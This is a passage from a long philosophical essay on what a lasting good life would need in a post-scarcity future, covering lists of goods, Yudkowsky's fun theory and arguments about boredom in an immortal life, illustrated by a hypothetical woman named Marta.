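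Katja Grace, another researcher, objected to the fragility argument in 2022 by pointing to programs that generate pictures of faces. The pictures have noses even though nobody wrote down that a face needs one. A machine that learns from examples can pick up many things its makers would have forgotten to list. But these programs imitate photographs. When researchers search instead for the image that a face-recognising program scores highest, they can get something no person would call a face. Imitation also needs examples, which exist for faces but not for Marta's third month in a plastic world.

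The fragility argument is therefore more convincing as a warning against giving a single short principle to a system that will push it as far as possible than as a proof that any future with an incomplete set of values would be worthless.

### The lists

In *Ethics* (1963), the American philosopher William Frankena listed the things that people have held to be good in themselves, including life and activity, health and strength, pleasure and contentment, knowledge and wisdom, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, justice, harmony in one's life, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace and security, adventure and novelty, and a good reputation. He thought they could all stay on the list provided that only the experience of them counted as good. Under that condition, Nozick's experience machine could supply nearly everything on the list.

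John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, listed seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980): life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. By practical reasonableness he means using one's own intelligence to decide how to live. He ranks none of these goods above the others.

Philosophers often cite the list of goods in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though he offered it only as an illustration. It includes moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. He also listed things that are bad for people, such as being deceived, losing liberty or dignity, and enjoying cruelty. Marta's evening in the tank would count as being deceived, even though she arranged it.

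Nussbaum drew up her list to set out opportunities that governments should offer people, who could then turn them down. It names ten "central capabilities", or things that a just society must enable each person to do and be: living a life of normal length; bodily health; bodily integrity; using the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachments; practical reason; belonging with others; living in relation to animals and nature; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings.

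Psychologists arrived at shorter lists by asking what goes with good mental functioning. In 1989, Carol Ryff proposed six components: self-acceptance, good relations with others, autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, purpose in life and personal growth. These may not all be separate. Kristen Springer and Robert Hauser analysed large American surveys in 2006 and found that the scales for four of the six overlapped so much that they were barely distinguishable.

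According to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people have only three basic needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (close connection with other people). In 2001, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues asked students to recall their most satisfying recent experiences and rate how far each had met ten possible needs. The theory's three needs were consistently among the top four, along with self-esteem, while money and luxury scored low.

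Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate argued in 2022 that psychologists had overlooked a kind of good life. They call it psychological richness, a life of varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. A year abroad might add to it without being especially happy or meaningful. When Oishi and his colleagues made people in nine countries choose between a happy life, a meaningful one and a rich one, most chose happiness, and between about 7 and 17 per cent in each country chose richness. A future planned without richness would bore these people, who would number in the tens of millions in a country the size of America.

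The table groups similar items together, which hides some real differences in what their authors meant by them.

| Good | Who lists it | What abundance would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship and love | Frankena, Finnis, Nussbaum, Ryff, Deci and Ryan; Parfit lists parenthood | Mostly survives, though friends would need each other's help less |
| Directing one's own life | All except Oishi and Westgate | Matters more, because there is more to choose |
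| Knowledge | Frankena, Finnis, Parfit, Nussbaum | Survives, but machines may make the discoveries |
| Beauty | Frankena, Finnis, Parfit, Nussbaum | Survives |
| Skill and achievement | Frankena, Parfit, Ryff, Deci and Ryan | Doubtful where the point was a useful result |
| Play | Finnis, Nussbaum | Survives |
| Novelty | Frankena, Oishi and Westgate | Survives, unless a very long life uses it up |
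| Virtue | Frankena, Parfit | Survives, with fewer occasions for courage or charity |
| Life and health | Frankena, Finnis, Nussbaum | Still good, but nobody has to work for them |
| Material security | Frankena, Nussbaum | Loses most of its point |

Health and material security disappear from Marta's plans for different reasons. Once microscopic robots look after her body, she no longer has to think about her health, but she is still better off for being healthy. Savings only ever protected her against poverty, so when nobody can be poor, she loses nothing by not having them.

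### Why these goods?

Critics have long complained that objective list theorists don't explain why knowledge and play belong on the list but tidiness doesn't. A hedonist can say what all good things have in common, while a list seems to contain whatever its author happens to admire.

List theorists answer that every theory of what is good has to stop explaining somewhere. A hedonist's list has one item, and if someone asks him why pleasure is good, he can only tell them to pay attention to what it feels like. Finnis gives much the same reply about knowledge. He adds that anyone who seriously argues that knowledge isn't worth having is offering that claim as something worth knowing. This argument works only against people who enter the debate, because someone who ignores the question doesn't contradict herself.

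Other philosophers try to explain the list by human nature. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), argues that a good life develops the capacities that make us human, such as our ability to form complex beliefs and carry out complex plans. This would explain why knowledge belongs on the list and tidiness does not. This explanation faces a problem in a plastic world, where Marta can edit her nature. If she removes her curiosity, either knowledge stops being good for her, or it stays good because of a nature she no longer has.

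That case also raises a worry about any list of goods. Railton thought that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she values. *AI Wellbeing* calls this the "resonance requirement" and counts it in favour of desire theories. Suppose Marta has knowledge, friends and beautiful surroundings but cares about none of them. It seems odd to say that her life is going very well. Parfit suggested a compromise, on which what is good for her is to take part in worthwhile things while strongly wanting to do so. In a plastic world, Marta could be given both the worthwhile things and the desire for them, and the compromise does not say whether a desire she had installed would count.

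The lists also come from particular cultures. Ryff built hers largely from the ideas of European and American psychologists, and a reader raised to put family before self may wonder why it includes autonomy but not duty to parents. Nussbaum addressed this by keeping her list open to revision, and after talking with women in India, she put more emphasis on bodily integrity and owning property. To test Deci and Ryan's list across cultures, Beiwen Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States in 2015. In all four countries, those whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better met had higher well-being, even if they did not say they particularly wanted those things.

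This is decent evidence that the three needs are not peculiar to Americans. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a survey about three needs cannot reveal a fourth. Agreement among the seven lists also counts for less than it seems to, because the lists are not all independent. Finnis and Nussbaum both drew on Aristotle, and Ryff and self-determination theory share roots in mid-twentieth-century humanistic psychology.

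Even with a correct list of goods, a planner would have to decide how much friendship is worth how much knowledge. The weights that Benjamin and colleagues got from surveys apply only to small changes from present lives. She would also have to decide how the goods should fit together over time, which most lists leave out. Of the seven lists here, only Frankena's and the one from Oishi and Westgate mention novelty. A planner who followed Finnis's list could fit all seven of his goods into one day, with a friend, a game, a beautiful view, a new idea, a wise decision and a prayer, and then repeat that day.

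## What does fun theory say a lasting good life needs?

Finnis's seven goods fit into one repeated day because his list covers what is good for people but not how they get it. Yudkowsky's fun theory is mainly about how people get good things, which he thinks determines whether they can keep enjoying life after they have solved all their ordinary problems.

LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists the 26 essays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory. He then condensed them into the *31 Laws of Fun*, as advice to anyone trying to imagine a world where people might want to live. A few of the laws are tips for novelists, and in several others he argues for novelty and for lives that keep getting better. The rest concern effort, control, company, pain and purpose.

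### Challenges instead of chores

Yudkowsky argues that an ideal future should remove drudgery to make room for better challenges. He is responding to the common prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. A good game is full of difficult tasks, and people pay to play it. If a player could buy software to get her past the hard parts, and then more software to get her past the rest, she would end up staring at a screen that said "YOU WIN". On this view, Marta should no longer have to dispute her medical bill, and should have something harder than bookkeeping to do instead.

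He makes an exception for goals where only the result matters. If someone had worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years and an alien offered to sell her one for thirty dollars, he thinks she should buy it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of solving the problem. But cancer needs to be cured only once, and a goal that has to last for centuries must be worth pursuing as well as worth reaching.

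The closest research is on flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for complete absorption in a task. He proposed that it comes when a task is hard and the person is just skilled enough to do it. Carlton Fong and colleagues combined 28 studies in 2015 and found a moderate link between this balance and flow. In a 1989 study, Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre asked 78 workers to report what they were doing and how they felt whenever a pager went off. The workers were doing tasks that were both hard and within their skills about three times as often on the job as in their free time, yet on the job they more often wished they were doing something else. Yudkowsky could say they were wishing for the wrong thing. They may also have disliked having to work, however absorbing the work was, and a world without jobs would remove that complaint.

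Other laws are about people using their own skills. Hunter-gatherers carved their own flutes and played their own music, while people in imagined futures tend to press buttons that do more and more for them. Yudkowsky would ask what people in such a future can do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they know how to build. He also wants their surroundings to engage all their senses, more like a savannah than a windowless office, unless they have changed their bodies and brains to suit something else.

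People seem to value what they make. In a 2012 study, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had some people assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. The builders offered 63 per cent more to keep theirs. But a reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Living By Your Own Strength* asked who would make all her own tools when she could buy perfect ones and spend the time on her own life. If Marta wants to play the flute, she might enjoy having to carve one first, or she might find it a nuisance. She can't tell from the law which of her tools she ought to make.

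People's actions should also have lasting consequences. Video games have brought tears to Yudkowsky's eyes, but he says that saving the world in a game never felt like helping one real person, because the events stopped mattering when he put the game away. He therefore rejects a utopia of one excellent game after another. A reader replied that players can learn from a game, talk about it and play it with friends. That seems right, and it makes this requirement easier to meet than it sounds. If Marta has played cards with her son every Sunday for thirty years, the games are part of her life story, whoever won them.

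### Minds that overshadow ours

Marta's efforts might have consequences and still look pointless beside those of a far greater mind. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), using the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens are beautiful and healthy, have no use for money, and live for about four hundred years, while vast artificial intelligences called Minds run their ships and cities. Banks writes that the only desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is the desire not to feel useless. Some citizens leave to help less fortunate civilisations, but a Mind could do that better too.

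Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the divine lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help defeat the White Witch, but their help matters little because Aslan musters the army before they arrive and defeats her himself. Yudkowsky objects to the Minds being there at all, so laws against meddling would not resolve his complaint. He expects that most readers would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom with nobody so far above them.

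He suggests that designers could either keep the great minds away from where people live their lives, or give people emotions that let them not mind being unnecessary. For people now alive, he prefers the first option. The AI that ran things in the background would, if possible, not be conscious, so that it would not be a new main character. Humans would slowly grow into greater minds themselves.

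That plan may only postpone the problem. One reader pointed out that among six billion people, somebody will want to grow as fast as possible, and everyone else will then be outclassed. Holding that person back because others aren't ready for someone so clever would need a separate justification.

Religion also gives some reason to doubt that being overshadowed ruins a life. Billions of people believe in a God who could do everything they do better than they can, and in surveys religious people tend to rate their lives as more meaningful than other people do. Yudkowsky thinks Christianity has the same flaw as Narnia, but most believers think God has left them something to do and cares how they do it. Perhaps Marta could live happily near a greater mind as long as it didn't do her part for her.

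### Small enough to matter

Other human beings can overshadow Marta too, if there are enough of them. *Dunbar's Function* (2008) begins with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, with the size of social groups in 36 genera of primates. Extending the trend to humans gave him a group size of 148, with a margin of error from 100 to 230. Yudkowsky calls a literal reading of this number "more or less bogus". He puts a close-knit band of hunter-gatherers at 30 to 50 people, and cites research on the online game World of Warcraft in which guilds of about 50 had the densest ties between members. His argument only requires that human brains suit groups much smaller than a country.

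In a hunter-gatherer band, anyone who disliked a decision could argue with the chief or leave with a few friends. Marta has never met her prime minister and cannot start her own country. A member of a band could also be the best at something. If 50 people recognise 50 skills, each of them can be the best at one, but if eight billion people recognise ten thousand skills, only one person in 800,000 can. Marta also hears about the winners every day, as if they lived next door. She could invent a sport and be its world champion, but hardly anyone would care.

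Dunbar's number has not held up well. Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues redid the calculation in 2021 and got margins of error as wide as 4 to 520. Dunbar also looked for groups of about 150 among modern hunter-gatherers, but he acknowledged that they may be a poor guide to people in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago (Goff 2025, *Dunbar's Number*). The claim about comparison has better support. In a 2003 study of more than 100,000 fifteen-year-olds in 26 countries, Herbert Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau found that equally able students generally thought less of their own ability if they went to schools where average ability was higher.

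Dunbar's later paper *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* (2022) uses homicide to measure the strain of living in larger groups. Homicide rose steadily with group size among hunter-gatherers, but not among settled farmers, who had institutions for managing quarrels. This supports the small-community law but also suggests that good institutions can make up for some of the harm of living in a large group. One of Yudkowsky's readers also noted that migrants keep choosing to live among people richer than themselves, though many move for wages, which would not matter in a post-scarcity world.

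### Partners made to order

A small community would do Marta little good if its members stopped needing one another. In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), Yudkowsky discusses an online chat remark that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a great improvement for most of humanity. He uses "catgirl" to mean a romantic partner who is not conscious and exists only to please. He accepts the remark as a minimum standard, since anyone whose vision of the future is less fun than the volcano lair should propose the lair instead. But he would leave out the catgirls, because love is about the most complicated thing people do. It involves another person's brain, and sympathy ties each lover's feelings to the other's. With a made-to-order partner, people would get the pleasure from something much simpler.

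He grants that, on average, what men want does not match what women have to offer, or vice versa, so many people end up frustrated. He proposes nudging the desires and behaviour of both sexes slightly, until most people can find a partner, though not a perfect one.

One reader objected that a designed partner need not be easy company, just as the world's best chess player might find a computer more interesting to play than any human. This answers the complaint about simplicity, but Marta might also want her partner to be glad when she came home, and a machine that is not conscious cannot be glad. Another reader asked whether such a partner would be worse than involuntary celibacy. Yudkowsky concedes that he may be prejudiced, and that he cannot show why people who don't share his wish should have to follow it.

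### Options that do harm when nobody takes them

Yudkowsky thinks an offer can make someone's life worse even if she refuses it, so letting people say no would not make it safe to offer them everything. In *Harmful Options* (2008), he accepts that this could not happen to a perfectly rational agent who could weigh options effortlessly, because she could ignore the bad ones. But people regret what they pass up. Suppose Marta's favourite dessert on a menu of two is worth 10 to her, and regret over each dessert she turns down reduces that by 0.5. She ends up with 9.5. On a menu of fourteen she may find a dessert worth 12, but regret over the other thirteen takes away 6.5, which leaves 5.5.

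He had not read the psychologist Barry Schwartz's book *The Paradox of Choice*, but he drew on some of the research behind it, and on earlier findings that losses hurt 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Later research supports that ratio fairly well. Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates in 2024 and put it at about 2. The evidence that too many choices put people off is weaker. In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 30 per cent of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent at a display of 24. But Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect of almost zero. Alexander Chernev and colleagues concluded in 2015 that large selections put people off in some conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they like. Both of these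 conditions would apply to someone choosing among lives that nobody has yet lived.

Yudkowsky also recalled an experiment in which refusing a cookie left people worse at later mental tests. In the best-known study of this kind, from 1998, people who had to eat radishes instead of cookies gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle. When 23 laboratories in 2016 and 36 in 2021 tried to reproduce the general effect, they found almost none.

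His best example, which doesn't depend on this research, is an imagined computer game with a corridor that leads past every enemy to the prize. The player can always see it out of the corner of her eye. She never takes it, but each fight feels a little foolish because she could have avoided it. One reader felt this in *Skyrim*, which lets players lower the difficulty at any time. Marta would feel it too if she could have Portuguese added to her brain tonight and opened the textbook instead. But marathon runners pass bus stops all along the route and don't seem to mind, so a shortcut may spoil an activity only for someone who partly wants the result.

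*Devil's Offers* (2008) is about temptations so strong that giving in once is enough to do the damage. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, superintelligences will provide brain alterations and any other dangerous pleasure a citizen asks for, so she has to resist at every moment of a very long life. If she has a 99.99 per cent chance of resisting on any given day, she has a 31 per cent chance of giving in at least once within ten years, and an 84 per cent chance within fifty.

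Yudkowsky would let people harm themselves, but only by their own strength, with less help the more dangerous the act. Someone who wanted to stimulate her own pleasure centres would have to learn the neuroscience first, perhaps without textbooks, and he hopes that by then she would know better. He points out that nobody considers it tyranny when gravity keeps a six-year-old out of space, and that an adult who studies hard enough can still build a spaceship.

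However, expertise is a doubtful safeguard. One reader objected that being able to recreate a power from scratch is not a strong sign that someone will use it well. Anaesthetists understand opioids better than almost anyone, yet they are over-represented among doctors in treatment for addiction, though easy access probably explains much of that. Other readers preferred a contract from Wright's own novel, which appoints a guardian to keep the signer away from addictions, by force if necessary. Marta would then need willpower only on the day she signed, provided that she could not cancel the contract in a moment of weakness. This seems better than hiding the textbooks because it leaves the decision with her.

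Yudkowsky admits that he used to assure people that a superintelligence would respect all their choices, partly because he feared what they would think if he said otherwise. He came to believe that a benevolent one might rightly withhold some offers. But withholding offers works only if people can tell that the superintelligence is benevolent before it starts deciding what to offer them.

### Why minds should change last

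Under one of the laws, people should first see what they can do by changing their surroundings, and then prefer small changes in the mind to large ones. So if shortcuts tempt Marta and greater minds make her feel useless, engineers shouldn't start by editing those feelings away, even though they could.

Yudkowsky's *Changing Emotions* (2009) uses the example of a man who wants to spend a week as a woman to show how hard large changes to a person are. Even if only his body changed, his brain would have to learn new sensations and movements, and a judo master would lose his skill unless it was rewritten too. If his desires stayed the same, he would in effect be a man wearing a female body. Rewriting his desires all at once might replace him with somebody else. Rewriting them gradually would mean designing a series of intermediate brains that all worked, though evolution had never tested any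 of them. He would also need to keep his old brain circuits alongside the new ones, because his memories would depend on them. At the end of the week, the new person might not want to change back, and it is not clear why the old person's wish should bind her.

One reader, a transgender woman, rejected the assumption that biology fixes so much of how men and women behave. She described gender as a social identity, something like a religion. If she is right, the change would be much easier than Yudkowsky supposes. The worry about wanting to change back would still apply to other changes to a person's mind.

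Suppose an engineer makes Marta's house too hot. She dislikes it and turns the heating down. If he makes her love heat instead, she sits there sweating and contented. She notices mistakes in her surroundings because her wants have stayed the same, but a mistaken change to her wants may leave her unable to notice the mistake.

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease provide a real example. Doctors prescribe them to help patients move, and they work by imitating dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that 17 per cent of those on these drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

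A time limit might be one safeguard. A reader of *Devil's Offers* noted that Windows XP restores the old screen settings after a few seconds unless the user confirms the new ones. Marta could arrange for her mind to change back after a week, and then decide, with her old wants back, whether to repeat the experiment. But on the seventh day she might beg to keep her changed mind, and somebody would have to change her back against her will.

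### Pain, rescue and one's own strength

Yudkowsky is less sure what to do about pain. In *Serious Stories* (2009), he says that Pearce is very probably right that technology could abolish suffering. He is struck that, in the present world, a torturer with simple tools can cause more pain in seconds than the pleasure anyone can give in hours. He leans towards "the path of courage", which would remove the pain that destroys people and make them stronger. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts, but "no broken people". He concedes that this may appeal to him only because it is the smaller change. He also does not know what he would tell children who grew up in such a world, who might see heartbreak as the next thing to abolish.

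Two of fun theory's laws conflict when some danger is kept in the world. People should live by their own strength, but nobody should spend her life in a wheelchair because she looked away for two seconds. If Marta takes up climbing, a machine that always caught her would make her skill irrelevant, but without one a slip could kill her.

Yudkowsky describes a similar problem in *Free to Optimize* (2009), using money instead of mountains. An AI wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. She seems to have earned nearly all of the money herself, but the AI would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing, so her willingness to work made no difference to the total. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI would have interfered less if it had given her $1,000,000 whatever she did, because anything she earned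 would then have increased her total. The last column below adds a rule he does not discuss, with a much lower guarantee.

| Predicted earnings | Total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total if it gives $1,000,000 regardless | Total if it tops her up to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |

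The machine that always catches Marta is like the guarantee of $1 million, since she ends every climb unhurt however well or badly she climbs. The guarantee of $100,000 is like a mountain where a fall can break her leg but never her neck, so she is protected from the worst outcomes but otherwise how she fares depends on her skill.

Yudkowsky would build such protection into the world as stable rules that are the same for everyone and simple enough to learn, instead of having a guardian watch over each person. People pray to anything that resembles a god, he says, but nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because they can learn how it works and plan around it. Stable rules also avoid a trick he rejects, in which a guardian pretends that it won't help and then does. People may want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

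But somebody would still have to decide how bad the worst fall should be. Some mountaineers want the danger to be real, while Marta's son would gladly give up her independence to keep her from getting hurt. If she broke a leg and a machine could have prevented it, she would be entitled to ask why it hadn't. Yudkowsky leaves satisfying all the laws at once "as an exercise to the reader", at least for now.

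Protecting people from the worst would also take away some of altruists' purpose, because they now notice victims first and a good world would have few. Yudkowsky doesn't think rescuers' need for purpose justifies keeping victims. He argues that if there were nothing more to life than ending suffering, people might as well end life. In a better world, they could still care about friends and family, truth and freedom, and shared projects.

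### The evidence, and whose taste it reflects

Yudkowsky reached many of these laws by asking what he would want, which is better evidence of his own preferences than of other people's. He supported them with evolutionary psychology, which explains present emotions by the problems they solved for our ancestors. It may explain why people feel comfortable in small groups, but it can't establish whether that feeling is worth keeping. Yudkowsky himself doubts that people should keep the capacity for racial prejudice, whatever its origins.

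Yudkowsky also learned from writing fiction. He had read in books on writing that stories need conflict and pain, and he came to suspect that if he couldn't think of a story he would want to read about a world, he might not want to live there either. LessWrong's *Fiction* quotes him as saying, "Nonfiction conveys knowledge, fiction conveys experience," and a good novel might well help Marta imagine an ordinary day in utopia. But he concedes that the best story and the best life follow different standards, since a story may benefit from assassins that hardly anyone misses in their own life. A reader of *Serious Stories* complained that much of the argument still depended on storytelling. The overshadowing argument is especially open to this complaint. Aslan may spoil the plot for a reader, but after a hundred years of winter, the people of Narnia probably wouldn't have wanted him to leave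 the witch to the children.

Many of the laws overlap with the older lists. The laws about control, skill and other people cover Deci and Ryan's three needs. Yudkowsky adds conditions that the lists mostly lack: people should earn some goods themselves, live in groups small enough that each person matters, and not have every option within reach. He takes health and material security for granted. He says little about beauty, justice or virtue, and notes at the end that he didn't happen to write about humour.

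Yudkowsky's laws also leave out rest, which may reflect his own circumstances. In *Varieties of Doom* (2025), a LessWrong writer applies Yudkowsky's remark about the tired peasant's heaven to LessWrong itself, whose members are in a hurry to defeat death and imagine an ideal future shaped by that hurry. Banks acknowledged the same limitation in his own vision. When CNN asked whether he would like to live in the Culture, he called it his "secular heaven" and said he hadn't surveyed humanity about what anyone else wanted (quoted in Jacobs, *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, 2009). Someone who would be happy in the Culture might find a world built to Yudkowsky's laws exhausting.

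A hedonist would ask why anyone should build a world around such tastes when people could change what they enjoy. If Marta dislikes being second-best, engineers could remove the dislike and leave the Minds in place. LessWrong's answer is that people can only start from their present values, so fun theory has to serve those. But present values include wishes to be different, and Yudkowsky expects people to change their emotions eventually. He doubts that anyone will want to still be craving chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun goes cold. His case for caution is strong while editing minds is dangerous, but it would weaken as people learned to do it safely.

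If they did learn, some of the laws would matter much less. Marta would apparently lose nothing if she stopped minding that a machine played the flute better, so the laws on overshadowing and small communities may only be good advice for people with our emotions. Her wish for a lover who is really there is different, because if engineers removed it, she would still be alone even though she no longer missed him.

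## Would an endless good life run out of new things?

Several of Yudkowsky's laws depend on there always being something new to do, and in a long enough life there might not be. Suppose Marta takes the treatment that keeps her at thirty-five. She learns Portuguese, then the flute, then climbing, and after several thousand years nothing left to try appeals to her. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that something like this would eventually happen to anyone.

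Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her. At 337 she finds everything joyless, refuses another dose and dies. In Williams's terms, she had run out of categorical desires, which give someone a reason to go on living, such as wanting to see a child grow up. Conditional desires cannot do this, because people have them only on the assumption that they will be alive. For example, someone can want painkillers for tomorrow without wanting to be alive then.

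Pereira and Timmerman (2020) reconstruct the argument as a dilemma in *The (un)desirability of immortality*. Given enough time, Marta will satisfy or lose interest in each of her categorical desires. If her character stays the same, she will form no new ones and become intolerably bored. If she forms new ones, her character will have changed so much that the woman who goes on living will not be Marta, or at least will not be someone whose life Marta now has reason to want. Either way, she has no reason today to want to live past that point.

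Elina's case is weak evidence for this. It seems unlikely that everyone would run out of interests within three hundred years, and some people find almost everything interesting. The argument has to hold for these people too, over any length of time.

### Pleasures that come back

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are "self-exhausting", such as solving a particular puzzle, which few people want to do twice, while others are repeatable. Someone can enjoy a favourite song hundreds of times if they leave long enough between hearings, and with enough repeatable pleasures in rotation, they need never be bored.

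The answer depends on how fully a pleasure recovers between repetitions. Suppose a song is worth 10 to Marta when it is fresh, and she plays it once a month. If it is always fresh again by the next month, about thirty songs like it could give her a fresh one every evening forever. But if each hearing permanently removes 1 per cent of the remaining value, the song is worth only about 5 after six years, and even endless hearings would add up to only 1,000, the value of a hundred fresh ones. A reader of Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* suggested a pattern in between, in which strawberries eaten every six months may never be as good as the first time but may not keep getting worse either.

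The philosopher Shelly Kagan expects even varied pleasures to become dull eventually. After billions of great paintings, he thinks, there would still be some you hadn't seen, but none "new in a way that can still engage you afresh". Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) reply in *Immortality and Boredom* that this treats life as a library with a fixed number of books, when people keep writing more. That doesn't quite answer Kagan, who could say that the ten-millionth novel would feel like the others even if someone had just written it. Their better reply is that people get more from art than information. Friendship is similar, since each new friend is a different person even to someone who has had thousands, and they think it would be bizarre to say of it, "I've gotten what there is to get out of it."

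They also quote Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years. But people enjoy water so much because they get thirsty, and microscopic robots could keep Marta from ever being thirsty. A world that met every need before she felt it would remove some of what renews these pleasures, unless she chose to keep getting thirsty, hungry and tired.

Fischer grants that a life of good meals, music and sex would lack much of what people value, but he holds that it would still give someone a reason to prefer living to dying. This seems right, and it is enough to answer Williams's claim that Elina Makropulos would have no reason at all to go on living. It does not show that such a life would be the best use of a world without limits.

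### Turning into someone else

Marta might prefer to change, but then she faces the other half of the dilemma. Pereira and Timmerman support Williams with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A cure would give her about sixty more happy years, but it would also make her hate the sports she now likes, drop her closest friends and take up projects that now seem bizarre to her. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate to take the cure or refuse it.

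But the cure changes her all at once, while most people change gradually. Suppose Marta always has ten projects, and every ten years she finishes one and starts another. In ten years she will still have nine of her present projects, but in a hundred she will have none. The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell compares such projects to the overlapping threads of a rope, and thinks they give a person reason to care about her distant future self. Marya Schechtman answers that someone can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. Most people would hate to learn that they were going to become political fanatics, even if the change would take forty years.

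But the fanatic may disturb people because he is worse, not just different. David Benatar points out that Williams's argument would also give small children no reason to grow up. At seven, Marta would have been baffled to learn that she would one day enjoy keeping accounts, but it was still good for her to grow up. If becoming a bookkeeper didn't leave her worse off, it is hard to see why an equally surprising change at 700 would have to.

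Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone needs to want the whole of an endless life in advance. In *Continuous Improvement*, he says he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. Marta can't picture what she will care about in the year 9000, but on this view she doesn't have to. She can let her future self decide whether to keep living, as long as she will be free to stop.

### Learning uses up its source

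Someone who is willing to change still needs something that makes the change worthwhile. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software. Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before this, he spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, wrote over three hundred comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. At random intervals, a program gives him a new interest and makes him find it engrossing.

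Yudkowsky calls the passage horrifying because Peer learns nothing from the last table leg that he hadn't learned from the others. He takes it to imply that Peer has run out of better things to do. One of his readers replied that the program had just happened to pick carving next, which fits the passage better. The worry remains, though, that a clever immortal could run out of better things to do.

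Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone solving her first cube can discover general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second cube may still be hard, but she already has those ideas, and a larger cube will probably teach her less than the first did. He says that learning is fun but uses up fun, and that someone who generalises quickly uses it up sooner.

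The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber put a similar idea into mathematical form. In his theory, an observer's reward for learning is the drop in the number of bits, or yes-or-no digits, needed to encode what she has observed. Suppose Marta notes each evening whether a neighbour's light is on. After a thousand evenings, her record takes 1,000 bits. Then she notices that the light is off every seventh night, a rule she can describe in 50 bits. She gets the reward of 950 only once, when she discovers the rule.

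| What Marta looks at | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's light, when she discovers the rule | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| The same record the next day | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A thousand tosses of a fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The coin tosses are new to her, but they have no pattern to find, so she gets nothing from them. This fits ordinary experience, in which static on a screen is as dull as a film one knows by heart. The formula also explains why people who generalise quickly tire sooner. If a second neighbour's light follows the same rule, Marta applies it at once and gains almost nothing, while someone who has to rediscover the rule gains another 950.

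It also limits how much reward a fixed supply of material can give. Marta can never save more than 1,000 bits on a 1,000-bit record, so endless reward requires endless new material with patterns she hasn't met. Schmidhuber allows for this. Ziesche and Yampolskiy's *Artificial Fun* (2016) quotes him as saying that one can have fun either by finding a better description of what one already knows or by going out and collecting more to describe.

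Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that people should stay slow, because he thinks the number of enjoyable problems grows faster than the mind does. Chimpanzees can busy themselves for a lifetime with tasks that would bore a human, but they will never understand a Rubik's Cube. As a mind grows, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others that were impossible become merely very difficult. Suppose the number of enjoyable problems grows only with the square of the mind's size, so that a mind ten times as large has a hundred times as many. They would last ten times as long if it solved them ten times as fast, but no longer than before if it solved them a hundred times as fast. The argument therefore works only if the number of enjoyable problems grows faster than the speed of solving them, and nobody has measured either.

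Yudkowsky uses the Busy Beaver problem to suggest that deep insights might never run out. The problem is to find the largest number of steps an idealised computer with a given number of internal states can take before it stops. For one to four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the answer for five is 47,176,870. The answer for six is too large to write out. No single program can compute all the answers, which suggests that larger machines keep doing things that no earlier insight covers. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but inconclusive.

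The example gives good reason to think that mathematics will never run out of new facts, but Marta may not want to spend her life on them. One reader could not see why solving yet another arbitrary mathematical problem would be better than carving another table leg. The same reader foresaw people copying insights directly between brains, so that a discovery would count only if nobody had made it before. Everyone might then have to share one supply of new discoveries, although many people now enjoy crosswords that thousands of others have finished.

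### A map of the fun space

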